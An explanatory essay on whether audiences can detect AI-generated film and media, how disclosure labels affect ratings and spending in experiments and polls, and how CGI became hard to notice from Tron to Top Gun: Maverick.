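On the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, members post pictures, videos and recordings and argue over whether AI made them. Tuğrulcan Elmas of the University of Edinburgh analysed this activity from May 2025 to April 2026 in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now*. In some posts, the submitter knows the answer and challenges the others to find it. After 12 hours, a bot publishes a score for how strongly the comments lean towards AI, along with the answer if the submitter has supplied it.

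Elmas had both the score and the answer for 285 posts. The community was right about 72.3% of them, while always answering "real" would have been right for 58%. It identified 95 of the 119 AI posts and wrongly flagged 55 of the 166 real ones, giving a d′ of about 1.3, well above the 0.77 of the students who judged DF26 clips. The two d′ values aren't directly comparable, though, because only 44 of the posts were videos and members choose what to submit.

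Elmas also used AI models to classify 10,745 comments that gave a reason. About 70% named a detail that the commenter could see or hear, such as a warped object, an impossible background or a strange hand. Some 10% checked whether something stayed the same from frame to frame. Fewer than 4% had traced the material to its source, for example with a reverse image search, yet source evidence appeared in 21% of the bot's summaries of whole discussions. (Part of that gap comes from the rules, which forbid giving away the answer in the challenge posts. Nearly all the summaries covered posts where the submitter really didn't know.)

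Elmas thinks this is why a group can do better than its members. One person who finds the original video can settle a long argument about a hand. Individual comments with reasons were right 66% of the time, while the community was right on 72% of a comparable set of posts. Having a few more people didn't help by itself, since the majority was right on only nine of 20 posts when three people gave a reasoned verdict. With four or more, it was right on 85% of 27 posts. These samples are small, and later commenters can read the earlier comments, so some of the agreement may be imitation.

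The films followed a similar pattern, in which viewers noticed something odd and somebody then looked up the credits, the supplier's website or an old article. A film's credits may help viewers identify AI use more than any frame of the film does.

Members of r/RealOrAI also became more suspicious over the year. Their odds of wrongly flagging a real post as AI rose by about 16% a month. They seem to have caught more of the AI posts as well, so their overall accuracy didn't change significantly.

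### Many viewers and many mistakes

Suppose only one viewer in 10,000 would spot a particular generated shot, and 50,000 people watch the film, which is a small audience for a studio release. On average, five of them will spot it. If they judge independently, the chance that nobody does is 0.9999^50,000, or about 0.7%, so the chance that at least one person does is about 99%. A larger audience would make detection even more likely, unless the shot had no visible flaw. If it does have one, the studio is relying on the viewers who notice it not to post about it.

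Those five people have to compete with everyone who is wrong. If one in 100 of a film's 1,000 shots is generated, a viewer with the DF26 students' hit rate (52.6%) and false-alarm rate (24%) flags about five of the ten generated shots and about 238 of the 990 filmed ones. Only about 2% of those suspicions are right, compared with about 10% when 50 of the shots are generated. (Ordinary cinema-goers would flag far fewer shots of both kinds, since they aren't trying.)

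The share of suspicions that are right rises to about 22% if ten such viewers judge every shot independently and only shots flagged by at least six of them count. The real improvement would be smaller because viewers tend to make the same mistakes, such as suspecting a filmed shot with strange lighting. Even at 22%, most of the flagged shots were filmed, so confirming that a shot used AI still takes a credit or an admission.

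### False accusations

A studio can't count on keeping generated shots secret, but one that didn't use any may also have trouble proving it. Viewers of *The Devil Wears Prada 2* thought an image of Meryl Streep's character working in a fast-food restaurant was AI-generated. The artist Alexis Franklin had painted it, and The A.V. Club's *The Devil Wears Prada 2 hired a real human artist* reports that the production wanted it to look like AI. Geo News' *How ‘The Devil Wears Prada 2' created film's AI-generated meme* reports that Franklin posted a time-lapse of the work as proof and that fans were delighted.

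That worked for one painting by one person. The webcomic artist David Revoy also shares time-lapses, but *When online commenters 'detect' my art as AI* (Revoy, 2026) collects dozens of comments that still accuse him of using AI or wonder whether he did. A film studio would have to produce camera originals and project files for a thousand shots, many of them from outside suppliers, and persuade people to look at them.

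Once people believe that something is AI-generated, they can find faults that seem to confirm it. In May 2026 an artist known as SHL0MS posted part of a real Monet water-lily painting on X and presented it as AI-generated. Fortune (2026) reports that commenters criticised its incoherent composition and muddled greens, one of them in more than 700 words. People who thought it looked like a good Monet had less reason to reply, so the comments don't show how many were fooled.

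"AI" has also become a general insult. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, studied 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books and found two kinds of suspicion. Some reviewers used "AI-generated" to mean shallow or formulaic. In other cases, several reviewers of the same book independently cited concrete evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist. This distinction is useful for films too. Other people can check Cook's count of the train's windows, but a complaint that a film looks like AI slop may only mean that its effects are poorly made.

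Studios and viewers may not agree on what counts as using AI. At Comic-Con in 2026, a remark about ChatGPT raised suspicions about an animated film, *Avatar Aang: The Last Airbender*. Comics Beat printed a statement from the animation studio Flying Bark that its artists had produced everything with traditional methods. The production designer wrote that he guessed a character artist had tried ChatGPT very early on for background research. Similarly, Hannan reports that *Everything Everywhere All at Once* used software from Runway to automate rotoscoping, which is tracing around figures in filmed footage. According to MovieMaker, co-director Daniel Scheinert told an audience that headlines linking the film to AI upset him because he thought of it as "frame by frame the opposite of an AI-generated movie". Both accounts can be true, since tracing around an actor doesn't generate one, but a studio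 that promises "no AI" has to be sure that none of its suppliers used such a tool.

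## Whether knowing that AI was used changes what people watch

Some viewers were angry when they learned that *Ice Cream Man* contained AI-generated animation. Their anger doesn't show how much the knowledge itself matters, because they had also seen the animation and may have thought it was bad. Researchers separate the effect of knowing from the quality of the work with a label experiment. They show everyone the same work, tell a random half of the participants that AI made it and the other half that a person did, and compare the ratings. With random labels, any difference too large to be chance must come from the label. The disclosure penalty is the fall in ratings under the AI label.

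Researchers often report the penalty as Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between the two average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. The largest set of experiments, on creative writing, found a *d* of 0.24. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen reader who was told a human wrote the piece would rate it higher than a randomly chosen reader who was told AI wrote it about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if labels made no difference.

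### Film pitches, adverts and short videos

Crosby and McKenzie (2025), in *The reel deal?*, ran the experiment closest to a cinema-goer's decision. They showed AI-generated pitches for films that didn't exist to 500 people in the US. Each pitch included a synopsis, director, cast, genre, age rating and running time. Half the participants were told that AI had come up with the ideas. Participants rated how much they expected to enjoy each film and how likely they were to see it in a cinema, rent it online or stream it. The two groups' ratings were broadly similar.

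That is good news for a studio that wants AI to suggest plots, but it has little bearing on generated video because, as Crosby and McKenzie point out, participants could assume that human directors and actors would make the film. The experiment was also fairly small. If each participant counts as one observation, a test of this size would miss a penalty of 0.24 about a quarter of the time.

TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance* reports that the research company MediaScience showed 900 Americans adverts with one of four AI labels or no label. The labels were a line of text in the first three seconds, the same text slightly later, text on screen throughout, and an icon on screen throughout. None of them significantly changed how much people liked the advert, how well made they thought it was, or which brand they chose.

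MediaScience has developed its own AI video platform, so it has an interest in this result. The groups may also have been too small for a modest penalty to show up. Memory of the advert scored 49 with a text label throughout and 36 without one, but TV Technology lists memory among the measures that showed no significant difference. A loss of similar size might not have been significant either.

Labels can also attract people. Lau, in *This Video Was Made by AI*, describes an experiment by Chen, Wang and Hao in which 479 people on a Chinese survey site judged a screenshot of a short product video. Those who saw an AI label thought the content was worse but were more inclined to engage with it, perhaps out of curiosity. Curiosity of that kind might sell some tickets to the first few AI features, and it would presumably wear off. (A screenshot is also a poor substitute for a video.)

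### Writing, music and pictures

The evidence is much stronger for creative writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants, run between March 2023 and June 2024. In most of them, participants read a poem or a short piece of fiction written by ChatGPT. The researchers told some participants that AI had written it and others that a poet or a participant in an earlier study had. *The authenticity penalty* (2026), a summary for publishers, reports that AI labels lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, and that the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments.

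The researchers spent much of the project trying to remove the penalty. According to their *Online Appendix*, neither having participants first read an article about AI's impressive abilities nor giving the AI a name and a gender made a reliable difference. Disclosing only partial use of AI didn't help either. In the last experiment, 1,572 people read prize-winning stories by human writers. Ratings fell by 0.393 points when the label named an AI model as the author, and by 0.390 when it named a person using one. A studio that describes a film as "AI-assisted" might therefore get little credit for the human work, if film audiences react as these readers did.

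Readers' ratings of authenticity seem to explain most of the penalty. In the experiments that measured authenticity, AI labels made the writing seem less authentic, and once the researchers adjusted for this, the remaining penalty was close to zero. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the penalty itself, because the researchers didn't randomly assign authenticity, and people who dislike a story for another reason may also call it inauthentic.

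*Art-ificial Intelligence*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers (Raj, Berg and Seamans, March 2023), reported instead that disclosure had no meaningful effect on how people evaluated creative content. So a single null result, such as the one for film pitches, may not hold up in further tests. The later finding of a penalty could also become outdated, since all 16 experiments were over by mid-2024. Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works, calls it an open question whether the penalty will persist, shrink or reverse as AI-made work becomes more common.

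A newer experiment seems at first to show that it has gone. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, had 254 people read one of two 200-word stories by Anthropic's Claude, labelled as the work of Claude, labelled as the work of an American writer called J. Taylor, or unlabelled. The labels made no significant difference to the ratings. But the average was 4.72 out of 7 with the human label and 4.52 with the AI label, a fall of about 4%. With roughly 80 people in each of those groups, the result fits a penalty of 6% as well as it fits none. (The unlabelled stories scored lowest, at 4.37, which is hard to explain with a simple dislike of AI.)

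The labels did strongly affect how much work people thought had gone into the stories. The typical guess was 148 minutes for J. Taylor and 6 minutes for Claude. People who guessed a longer time also tended to enjoy the story more, even among those who knew Claude had written it. This suggests that film-makers who use AI have a reason to publicise how hard they worked. Zack London's account of a team working 60 hours a week for a year may help *Gods Don't Give Gifts* more than a boast about making a film in a fortnight helped *Hell Grind*.

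Research on music suggests that an AI label may slightly reduce people's involvement in a story. In *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, Wu and Holmes (2026) played 300 people eight instrumental clips, half by human composers and half by AI software, labelled on screen as "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI". Listeners imagined a story for 57% of the clips with the human label and 50% of those with the AI label, regardless of who or what had composed them. They rated how engaging their imagined stories were on a six-point scale, averaging 3.42 with the human label and 3.23 with the AI label. The clips were a minute long and instrumental, so listeners had to invent any story themselves. A film supplies the plot, so a label might have less effect on viewers' involvement.

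Experiments with pictures find something similar. In *Where does the bias begin?*, artworks labelled as AI-made scored 4.67 for interest, about 5% below the 4.90 for those labelled as human-made. In an older experiment, *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, 119 participants each rated images with both labels, and the average gap was only 0.18 points. The gap was larger for how expensive a picture looked (0.45) and how skilful it was (0.30). The paper reports a *d* of 0.51, twice the result for writing, but this *d* measures how consistently participants marked down the AI-labelled images.

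These penalties are all roughly 4% to 6%. The agreement is partly luck, because the scales and questions differ, but a small penalty seems normal when people judge clearly labeled short works.

These experiments did not test the quality of AI's work. As Raj explained to PsyPost, the researchers always kept the writing the same and changed only what people believed about it. Critics disliked *Hell Grind* for faults that would have hurt it under any label, and a generated film has to overcome such faults as well as the penalty for being labeled AI.

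### What people tell pollsters

Polls suggest a far stronger reaction than the experiments do. YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025) asked 1,106 American adults whether various uses of AI were acceptable in making a movie. Some respondents were unsure.

| Use of AI | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Generating visual effects | 61% | 21% |
| De-aging an actor | 38% | 40% |
| Generating all visuals and sound from a human-written script | 33% | 42% |
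| An AI character in a role a human would normally play | 18% | 65% |
| An entirely AI-generated film without human actors or writers | 18% | 63% |
| Replacing all actors with AI characters | 11% | 75% |

The third and last rows describe nearly the same film, since a film whose visuals and sound are all AI-generated has no human actors. Yet three times as many people accepted it when the question mentioned a human writer as when it mentioned replacing actors. Many respondents were evidently reacting to whichever person the question made them think of, so support for the same film can vary considerably with a poll's wording.

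YouGov also asked whether an AI-generated character in a live-action film would "increase or decrease your interest in watching it". Of those asked, 53% said it would decrease their interest, 26% said it would make no difference and 6% said it would increase it. Among people under 30, 59% said it would decrease their interest. This age group was also the most likely to think they would notice such a character, at 61% compared with 22% of those aged 65 and over.

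The research firm NRG gathered more recent data on young viewers for Cheng's November 2026 article on Gen Z (roughly, people born between 1997 and 2012). Фильм Про's *Поколение Z против «ИИ-помоев»* reports that nearly two-thirds of Gen Z respondents considered it unacceptable to create main characters with AI, but 39% expressed some interest in films with AI elements, a higher share than among millennials or Gen X. Neither article's publicly readable version gives the wording of the questions, and "AI elements" could mean anything from colour correction to a synthetic lead. Young people may be both more curious about these films and more hostile to synthetic actors, because they know the technology better and many of them are looking for their first jobs.

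People react more harshly when asked about a work they already love. In Scientific American's *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, researchers asked people to name a favourite work of art, such as *Twin Peaks* or a Beatles album, and imagine learning that AI had made it without any human involvement. More than 62% said they would like it less, and 32% said their feelings wouldn't change. This is closer to discovering a forgery than to choosing a film to watch, because respondents had spent years admiring artists who, in this scenario, never existed.

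It could become common for viewers to learn that a film they liked was AI-generated. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that when people weren't told how pictures were made, they tended to think the ones they liked most were human-made. If film audiences do the same, they will tend to assume that a good generated film was made by people until someone reveals otherwise, and the viewers who liked it most will then be the most disappointed.

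### What people pay for and watch

People can say they would avoid something without giving anything up, so economists prefer to observe how they spend money or time. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) did this with a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the American author Jason Brown. All 654 participants read the same text, but the researchers told half of them that ChatGPT had written it, while the others believed it was Brown's. The researchers interrupted the story halfway and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus participants would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of dull typing they would do for it. They then drew an amount at random, and anyone who had offered at least that much gave the drawn amount and read on. Under this rule, participants do best by stating the most they would really give.

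The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, much as in the other writing experiments. But the amounts people offered to finish the story differed by only 0.2 cents, or about 1%, between the two labels, and the typing time they offered differed by less than 2%. Both groups spent about the same time reading. Even among the 37% who said they would pay more for human writing, people who saw the AI label offered about as much to finish the story as those who saw the human label, though they rated it half a standard deviation lower.

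The experiment has an important weakness as a guide to film audiences, because participants had already read half the story when they made their offers and may simply have wanted to know how it ended. Cinema-goers decide before the film starts, when the label may be one of the few things they know about it. Abel and Johnson acknowledge this limit. The stakes were also tiny, and participants chose in private, whereas people often choose a film with friends and have to defend their choice to them.

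The other evidence on behaviour is mixed. One of the experiments by Raj and colleagues offered readers another piece of writing if they gave up a ten-cent bonus, and the AI label made no significant difference to whether they did. The label had no clear effect on ratings in that experiment either, so this result adds little. In a working paper described in Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement found that people would pay less for AI-generated music once they knew its origin. Pop listeners accounted for most of the drop. Pop fans often follow particular singers, so pop music may be a better model for films with stars than a short story by an author few participants had probably read.

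Labels can't affect people who don't notice them. In the experiment by Todasco and Cesare, 14% of participants couldn't correctly recall the stated author minutes after reading the label. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (2025), Adena, Alabrese and colleagues tested real and AI-generated news photographs on 2,870 British adults. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little, and participants were poor at remembering where the photograph came from. A line in a film's closing credits, which might satisfy European law, would reach even fewer people, and only after they had paid to watch.

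Actual releases provide limited evidence of whether knowing about AI changes what people watch, because nobody assigns their AI labels at random. Jon Erwin's *Young Washington* sold plenty of tickets, but many buyers may not have known that its settings were AI-generated. Time spent watching Netflix was still growing slowly in the first half of 2026, after years of generative AI in its productions. That rules out a mass boycott, but few subscribers could have identified which shows used AI.

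Zack London's Instagram followers know he makes his films with AI, so his large following shows that this knowledge doesn't put everyone off. But his shorts and the trailer for *Gods Don't Give Gifts* are free and quick to watch, so their popularity is weak evidence of how many people would pay for a ticket and give up an evening.

Counts of AI serials and short dramas can also mislead, because a large output doesn't prove that many people watch each one. Chinese studios make many such dramas, but these are cheap enough to earn their money back from a tiny audience. The music business has the same problem on a larger scale. According to Music Business Worldwide, the streaming service Deezer receives about 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, around 44% of all new deliveries, but this doesn't show how often people play them. The Velvet Sundown, a band that passed a million monthly listeners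 on Spotify before its operators confirmed that AI had made the music, is better evidence of demand. Its success shows that people will listen to generated music when they don't know AI made it, but not whether they keep listening once they find out.

Handmade goods are probably the best precedent for a stated preference about how something is made. Abel and Johnson note that people pay more for them even when a machine-made version works equally well. That preference supports many potters and furniture makers, but most households still use factory-made plates. Films made by people could similarly become a smaller, more expensive market.

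### Whether a small penalty could cancel the savings

Suppose a $100 million film brings a studio $120 million after marketing and the cinemas' share. AI generation cuts the cost by 30.5%, as in the earlier budget example, and disclosure reduces income by 6.2%. The studio saves $30.5 million and loses about $7.4 million, so it gains about $23 million overall. Its income would have to fall by about a quarter to cancel the saving. But if AI saved only $5 million, the same 6.2% loss would exceed the saving. A modest penalty could therefore discourage studios from minor uses of AI that they have to disclose, while hardly affecting large ones.

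Ratings and income needn't fall by the same percentage, though. Only the small part of the public that most wants to see a film pays to see it. Suppose that interest in a film follows a bell curve, that the keenest 5% buy tickets, and that disclosure lowers everyone's interest by 0.24 standard deviations. The share still keen enough to buy tickets drops to about 3%, so the film loses 40% of its audience. For a free video that half the public would watch, the same shift reduces the audience by only 19%.

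On those assumptions, the film in the example would lose more than it saved. The 40% is probably too high, because it would require every potential viewer to know that AI was used and the film's biggest fans to mind as much as everyone else. Todasco and Cesare found that people who felt positive about AI were about as willing to recommend an AI-labelled story as a human-labelled one. Abel and Johnson's result suggests that the loss could be close to zero. Still, a penalty that looks trivial on a seven-point scale could matter a great deal at the box office, though much less on YouTube.

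A fully generated film can withstand a much larger penalty. If the film cost $10 million to make instead of $100 million, the studio would earn the same $20 million profit on an income of $30 million instead of $120 million, a drop of 75%. No label experiment has found a drop close to that size. If cheap generated films fail, it will more likely be because they aren't good enough or nobody has heard of them than because they are labeled as AI.

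Studios may also be tempted not to disclose their use of AI. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) presents an economic model of this choice on online platforms. If a maker discloses the AI, viewers value a work of quality *v* at *f* × *v*, where *f* is between 0 and 1. If the maker hides it and gets caught, they value the work at *k* × *f* × *v*, where *k* is a further discount for dishonesty. The model assumes that *f* is spread evenly over its range, so the average viewer discounts labelled work by half. The label experiments suggest a much smaller discount, with an average *f* of about 0.94.

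With *f* at 0.94 and an invented *k* of 0.8, hiding the AI is the better strategy as long as the chance of getting caught is below about one in four. Somebody will nearly always spot a visible flaw in a widely released film, but the chance that matters is the chance that most viewers hear about it before they buy a ticket. They probably will if the director is famous, but probably won't if the film is the thirtieth title on a streaming service's front page, so services have a reason to stay quiet about routine effects. However, Stat Significant's *How Much AI Will Audiences Accept in Music and Movies?* cites a 2025 poll in which 86% of people thought creators should disclose their use of AI.

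### Why actors may be different from backgrounds

In polls, people draw a clear line between performers and everything around them. In YouGov's American survey, AI visual effects were acceptable to more than three times as many people as an AI character in a human role. In the MediaScience study, 60% wanted a label when AI generated humans, compared with 46% for animals. YouGov (2026) found that 44% of British adults accepted synthetic performers as background characters, so even generated people may be tolerable if they stay at the back. (That survey dealt largely with advertising.)

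The experiments give some reason to expect the same distinction in viewers' behaviour. If viewers penalise AI video because it seems inauthentic, the penalty should be largest where they think they are seeing a person express something. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) found that readers objected most to AI in personal messages, which they called cold or insincere. For imaginative writing, disclosure could even make the author seem more competent. An actor's close-up is arguably more like a personal message, and a shot of a burning city more like imaginative writing.

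Evidence from studies of faces is mixed. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Eiserbeck and colleagues in which people saw real photographs but believed that some were AI-generated. The early brain response to smiles was much weaker when people thought the photograph was fake, but the response to angry faces did not change. If that carries over to film, a synthetic actor would have more trouble charming an audience than frightening it. But when Mitrevska and colleagues showed labelled faces to 30 people, the labels changed their eye movements without changing the signal of emotional engagement. Both experiments used still pictures, and viewers who have spent an hour with a character may respond differently.

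The main evidence against the idea that audiences mind AI more when it replaces a human performance comes from experiments on writing. Raj and colleagues expected readers to mind AI more in stories about people than in stories about animals, aliens or robots. In one experiment the penalty was smaller for aliens, but the next did not replicate this and found a larger penalty for animals on two of its three measures. Written characters have no actors, though, so readers had no performer to miss. None of these experiments compared an AI-labelled performance with an AI-labelled background in the same scene, and a producer would need that comparison to decide whether to hire an actor and generate only the setting.

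## How computer-generated imagery became hard to notice, and whether generated video will follow

People who expect Hollywood to absorb generated video often cite the history of CGI. Effects artists could make convincing metal with CGI in 1991 and convincing dinosaurs in 1993, but a computer-generated human face still divided audiences in 2016. Those limits were technical, but many people tell pollsters they draw a similar distinction with AI, accepting it in visual effects but not in place of actors.

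### From *Tron* to *Forrest Gump*

Disney's *Tron* (1982) takes place inside a computer, so nobody expected it to look real. It had about 15 minutes of fully computer-generated images, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How ‘Jurassic Park’ Made History 25 Years Ago, Propelling Computer-Generated Animation Forward*. Much of the rest of its electronic look came from older methods. *The Making of Tron* (Patterson, 1982) describes how the crew filmed the actors in black and white on mostly black sets, enlarged every frame onto sheets of film, and added the glow on an animation stand. More than 200 people in Taiwan inked the transparent sheets, working 12 hours a day, seven days a week, for four months. Computer images could serve as a simple background for actors, but the film-makers had no practical way to combine the two more closely. When a motorcycle materialises around its rider, the effect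 is conventional animation.

The villain of *Terminator 2* (1991) is made of liquid metal and appears in shots with real people. Turner (1991) interviewed Dennis Muren, who led the work at Industrial Light & Magic (ILM), the effects company behind *Star Wars*. About 35 people made some 45 to 50 shots. Muren had expected to finish only a third of them digitally and had prepared traditional backups for almost everything. Some artists turned down jobs on the film because they thought the storyboards were impossible.

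Muren's team could make a chrome figure but not a person with skin, so the actor Robert Patrick played the villain whenever he looked human. In one shot the villain walks through prison bars. The crew filmed Patrick without any bars, and the artists stretched that footage over a 3D model of his head as if bars were pressing into it. Then they added shadows to the dents and placed footage of the real bars on top.

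*Jurassic Park* (1993) was going to use stop-motion, in which animators move a model slightly between frames, until Steven Spielberg saw a computer-generated test. The finished film has six minutes of computer-generated dinosaurs and nine minutes of puppets, according to ILM's *Breathing Life into the Dinosaurs of Jurassic Park* (2015). The computer-generated dinosaurs appear in fewer than 60 shots. The animator Steve Williams, quoted in Cheat Sheet's *Jurassic Park Has Less Than 5 Minutes of CGI Dinosaurs*, said each frame took about ten hours to calculate. At that rate, a single computer would have needed nearly ten years to produce the six minutes.

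Audiences knew that the dinosaurs in *Jurassic Park* had to be some kind of trick, but they often had no reason to suspect one in *Forrest Gump* (1994). Tom Hanks and his opponent played table tennis without a ball, and animators added it later with motion blur, the smear that a fast object leaves on a frame of film. Other artists erased Gary Sinise's legs and repainted President Kennedy's mouth in archive footage to fit new dialogue.

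### Perceptual realism

These examples come from *True Lies* (Prince, 1996), an essay that gave film scholars a way to talk about such images. Many theorists had explained film's realism by its physical connection to whatever stood in front of the camera. A computer-generated dinosaur has no such connection, yet viewers found it lifelike. Prince proposed that an image is perceptually realistic if it "structurally corresponds to the viewer's audiovisual experience of three-dimensional space". By this definition, an image of something that doesn't exist can be realistic, as long as light, texture and movement behave as they do in daily life.

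In *Jurassic Park*'s kitchen scene, the metal tables and pans reflect the velociraptors, which makes them look as if they are in the same room as the children. When a herd of 24 smaller dinosaurs runs past the actors, each animal moves as if it might bump into its neighbours. The animators had to add that deliberately, because computer-generated bodies otherwise pass through each other.

Not every cue has to be right. A shot of a lakeside chateau in *True Lies* combines a mansion in Rhode Island, water in Nevada and a painting of the Alps. Kevin Mack, an effects supervisor, told Prince that no photographer could have exposed the house and the mountains so brightly at once, but that most viewers probably didn't notice.

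Prince's definition also fits generated video, though the cues get into the picture differently. CGI artists add each cue deliberately, whereas a video model learns from footage how things usually look. The model can therefore get the gleam of a liquid right and its level wrong, as in the juice clip that Shi and colleagues used. A CGI artist is more likely to get the geometry right but make the surface look like plastic.

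Prince called the new control over these cues revolutionary. Graphic Engine's *We Have Never Been Digital* argues instead that the change mixed old and new methods and came gradually and unevenly. The films mostly support this second view, since even the landmark shots depended on puppets, painted backgrounds and footage of actors.

### How artists made it blend in

Early computer-generated skin looked like plastic partly because rendering software mostly treated light as bouncing straight off it. When light hits real skin, some of it enters, scatters beneath the surface and comes out a little further along, which softens shadows and lets an ear glow when the sun is behind it. ILM refined its tools for simulating this scattering to create Davy Jones in *Pirates of the Caribbean: Dead Man's Chest* (2006), according to befores & afters' *Retro RenderMan* (2020). It also approximated how creases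 darken and how a coloured surface tints whatever is next to it. These calculations are slow, but *Yo Ho Ho!* (Robertson, 2006) reports that a shortcut from video games cut rendering times on the film from 12 or 13 hours to three or four.

An artificial object also needs the same lighting as its surroundings. On *Terminator 2*, the artists surrounded the computer model of the chrome figure with photographs of the set, so that its surface reflected the right room. For the steel mill scene they used moving footage, so sparks fall in the reflections as well as behind the figure. Crews now routinely record the light on a set, often by photographing a mirrored ball, so that artists can reproduce it later.

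Motion capture supplied the movement. The actors playing Davy Jones and his crew wore grey suits with patterned bands and performed on location, sometimes in two feet of water. Software worked out the position of each actor's body from the film image and applied it to a digital skeleton. Bill Nighy could therefore play Jones opposite the other actors, whereas in the usual method an actor performs away from the rest of the cast, in a studio surrounded by sensors. Animators copied Nighy's facial expressions by hand, and had to use tentacles to show a sneer because Jones has no nose. They worked with a program that flicked between Nighy's face and the creature's.

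Compositors then combine the pieces. Film laboratories used to do this by photographing one strip of film through another, and the joins often showed. In 1991 Muren could list only about nine earlier shots that had gone from film into a computer and back. Digital compositing let his team match the film grain of the metal man to that of the background. Compositing was still laborious fifteen years later. One shot in *Dead Man's Chest*, in which a sea monster's tentacle crashes through a ship, had 100 layers and took two and a half months to composite.

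Choosing suitable shots mattered as much as any of these techniques. Film-makers used computers to create a chrome man when they couldn't yet create realistic skin. They liked explosions and ruined cities partly because, as Smithsonian magazine notes, most viewers have never seen real ones. They also kept effects brief. In the prison-bar shot, Patrick walks and pauses for three seconds before the effect begins, so viewers first see ordinary footage. People making generated video have learned to choose shots in much the same way, which made the collapsing building in *El Eternauta* a sensible place to start.

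### Faces and the uncanny valley

Mid-1990s software could not handle hair, skin or muscles, a problem Mack called the "human hurdle". Viewers are also harder to satisfy when the image shows a person. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people warm to robots as the machines become more human, until the likeness is close but imperfect and the response drops sharply. He called this drop the uncanny valley. Hal Hickel, ILM's animation supervisor on Davy Jones, explained the effect to DVD Talk by comparing a nearly human robot to "an animated corpse".

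*Final Fantasy: The Spirits Within* (2001) attempted a whole cast of realistic digital people. Rendering its 141,964 frames took 960 workstations and four years, according to SlashFilm's *The Video Game Movie Flop That Caused Its Studio To Shut Down*, which says some of the expressions still look uncanny. The film cost $137 million and took $85 million, and its production company, Square Pictures, closed. BGR's *Alec Baldwin's Forgotten Final Fantasy Movie Deserves A Second Look* also notes complaints about the story, so the faces were not the only problem. The film's heroine, Aki Ross, was supposed to be a digital star who could appear in other films. Inverse observes that such stars never became common, although CGI is now everywhere, which is at least a reason for caution about investing in the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood.

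*The Polar Express* (2004) based its characters on motion capture of real actors, including Tom Hanks, but capturing how their bodies moved evidently wasn't enough to make the characters' faces lifelike. *A genuinely believable CGI actor*, in The Conversation, reports that more than one commentator called the people in this film and its director's later motion-capture films "creepy".

Davy Jones, two years later, was much more successful. Computer Graphics World's *All Hands on Deck* (2007) reports that most people in the audience thought he was Nighy in make-up. That is probably an impression rather than a measurement, but it is plausible. Jones appeared in 200 of the film's 1,100 effects shots, about 15 minutes in all. He was based on an actor's performance, and his design helped because no viewer knows how a man with 46 tentacles on his face should look. ILM was least sure about the eyes,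 so the crew put make-up around Nighy's in case the digital ones failed and they had to use his.

*Rogue One* (2016) had no such advantage, because it recreated a familiar human face. Peter Cushing had died in 1994, so Guy Henry played his old *Star Wars* role and ILM replaced Henry's face with a digital version of Cushing's. No Film School's *How ILM Brought Grand Moff Tarkin Back From the Dead* (2017) says this took 18 months. One difficulty was that the likeness vanished whenever Henry said "ah". ILM's John Knoll explains in SlashFilm's *A Subtle Peter Cushing Tic Threw A Wrench In Star Wars* that Cushing made the sound mostly by moving his lower lip, showing his bottom teeth, and Henry didn't.

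Some viewers found the result artificial, and others assumed they were watching a living actor. An effects artist writing in The Conversation was impressed but not fully convinced, and suspected that it distracted only people who knew Cushing was dead. The film's young Princess Leia, also digital, bothered audiences less, probably because she was on screen only briefly. Both observations suggest that a digital face may pass as real when viewers have no reason to study it.

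### Why "I can always tell" proves little

*Top Gun: Maverick* (2022) has 2,400 effects shots, though its publicity emphasised real flying. "Everything you see in this film, obviously it's for real," Tom Cruise told an audience, in a clip described in Defector's *Good, Bad, Or Invisible, CGI Makes Movies Unreal*. The crew often filmed one or two fighter jets and added the rest of the formation digitally (Hogg, 2023). A small L-39 stood in for an advanced Russian fighter, and artists covered it with a digital replacement that could also do things the L-39 couldn't. The crew usually filmed a real aircraft, which showed the artists how the light should fall, but the effects supervisor Jonas Ussing says in a video summarised by Cartoon Brew that the footage was often only a guide.

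The film's aerial coordinator, Kevin LaRosa Jr., told an interviewer that he thought audiences could tell when something was real (quoted in CinemaBlend's *Top Gun*), but audiences apparently thought a good deal of CGI was real.

Other films with a reputation for being real have similar totals, most of them from Hogg (2024), in *What Do You Mean, No CGI?*.

| Film | Shots |
|---|---|
| *Terminator 2* (1991), early estimate for ILM's work | 45–50 |
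| *Jurassic Park* (1993), computer-generated dinosaurs only | under 60 |
| *Dead Man's Chest* (2006) | 1,100 |
| *Top Gun: Maverick* (2022) | 2,400 |
| *Barbie* (2023) | 1,300 |
| *Napoleon* (2023) | 1,046 |
| *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), ILM's share | over 1,100 |

An effects shot can be anything from a real shot with a wire removed to an invented city. Only 20 of *Barbie*'s 1,300 effects shots were entirely computer-generated, but few people who saw the film would have guessed that it had anywhere near 1,300.

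A viewer who says "I can always tell" is making a selection error, because the effects viewers remember are the ones they noticed. *CGI is not bad, you just don't notice when it's good* (Berkowitz, 2015) compares CGI with make-up, which nobody sees when it is seamless. Suppose a film has 1,000 effects shots, 50 of which look wrong, and a viewer notices 40 of those and none of the others. Every effect this viewer remembers is a bad one, so they conclude that CGI looks fake and that they can spot it, although they missed 96% of it. Thinking harder won't help, because they remember the other 960 shots, if at all, as ordinary film. Testing the claim requires the production's own list of effects shots or a set of clips already labelled as containing CGI or not.

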